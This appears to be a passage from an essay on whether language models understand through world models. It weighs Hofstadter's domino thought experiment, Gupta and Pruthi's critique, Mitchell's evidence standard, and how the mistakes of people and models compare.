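One of their examples is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can run through the network many times. To test 641, someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes and tips the first. The falling dominoes set off loops that check whether smaller numbers divide 641. If one does, a signal runs down a row called the divisor stretch; otherwise, it runs down another called the prime stretch.

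Suppose someone watches a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. With a perfect world model of the dominoes, we could answer that the domino before it never fell, because the one before that didn't either, and so on back through the network. This is true, but a much better answer is that 641 is prime. That answer also lets us predict, without tracing the dominoes, that the same domino will stay up for 643, which is prime, and fall for 645, which is divisible by 5.

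An obvious reply is to add "641 is prime" to the states that the world model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi respond that if any abstract idea can count as a state, the theory can accommodate every case and no longer explains anything. The understanding would come from whatever one put into the states.

They have a point if researchers add such states only after a simpler model has failed. But researchers could test whether a network represents primality. They could train it on records of falling dominoes, then on records from a second machine with a different layout. A network that had learned only which dominoes knock over which would have to learn the second machine from scratch. A network that represented primality could learn it from a few examples, and editing that representation should change its predictions for both machines. Reading primality from the first machine with a probe would show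 little, because the last dominoes already give the answer.

The argument therefore works against a narrow idea of world models, but not against every kind of internal representation. Beckmann and Queloz would count a grasp of primality as principled understanding, and Mitchell already requires a world model to be abstract. The argument also doesn't refute Ng, who claims only that language models have some understanding, because someone who could predict what every domino would do without knowing about primes would still understand something about the machine.

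Gupta and Pruthi's other examples involve a stricter standard of understanding. They cite Henri Poincaré's remark that most people who check every step of a proof don't feel they understand it until they see why the steps come in that order. They also follow Karl Popper in holding that understanding Niels Bohr's model of the atom requires knowing which problem it solved. Bohr restricted electrons to certain orbits to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. By this standard, a student who could calculate those frequencies but didn't know that Bohr had set out to explain them would not understand the theory. Gupta and Pruthi accept that these are particular views of understanding and that others may fit world models better.

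### Mitchell's verdict

An argument that world models aren't enough for understanding leaves open whether they are necessary. Mitchell treats them as a key part of human understanding, so for her it matters a great deal whether language models have them. Her reasoning has two main premises:

1. The models that matter for understanding are causal and abstract, and easy to use for new questions.
2. The best evidence for internal models comes from networks trained on narrow domains, and large collections of heuristics might explain it.

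She concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models don't yet have strong evidence behind them.

This judgement is about the evidence available in 2025 and leaves open whether such models exist. It depends partly on the student researchers' report about Othello-GPT, which had not been peer reviewed as far as she knew. That report's evidence for heuristics is limited, so it can't count strongly against abstract models.

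Some later results are more favourable than those Mitchell discussed. The taxi network's street map is accurate and fairly easy to read, but it covers another narrow domain. In general language models, the marks that link people to countries or drinks are abstract in one respect, because they don't depend on the particular names, but they only connect facts stated in the text. Mitchell's standard requires a general language model to use an internal model to answer new kinds of question, and neither result shows this.

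Her standard is hard to apply in practice to the strongest systems, because outside researchers can often test the best commercial models only through their answers. They can look inside open models, but these are usually smaller and older. When a strong commercial model answers a new kind of question correctly, researchers outside the company may be unable to check how it did so.

### Comparing models with people

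All these standards come from human understanding, and people don't always meet them. When tested on Drożdż and Heilbron's stories about tidying a room, people gave the wrong location for about a quarter of the objects.

People understand many things even though their mental models contain gaps and contradictions, so gaps and contradictions in a language model don't prove that it lacks understanding. This answers an objection to the claim that language models understand, but it doesn't support the claim. The fact that people and models both make mistakes is no evidence that they have the same abilities when they get things right.

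The kinds of mistakes a model makes reveal more about its method than the number of mistakes does. CodeLlama can lose track of a pill because the text says a different pill was removed from a different box. That would be a strange mistake for anyone who pictured two boxes with a pill in each.

Mitchell thinks people probably also use a mix of abstract models and heuristics, but can't learn nearly as many special rules as a large network. If so, a network could rely on special rules for a much larger share of its work than people do and still match them on familiar problems, falling behind only when the problems are new enough.

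Beckmann and Queloz point out that people take shortcuts too, but can notice when a shortcut is failing, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They argue that this ability is a large part of why we trust people who understand a subject, even though those people sometimes make mistakes. Beckmann and Queloz see only scattered signs of it in language models, such as features that reflect how confident a model is.

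Researchers could test this contrast by giving people and models the same tasks, pointing out a contradiction in their answers, and checking whether they then correct their answers to related questions or only the one challenged. Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles would suit this well, since anyone can learn the rules in a minute. If the person or model has revised a picture of the seats, the correction should fix the related answers too.
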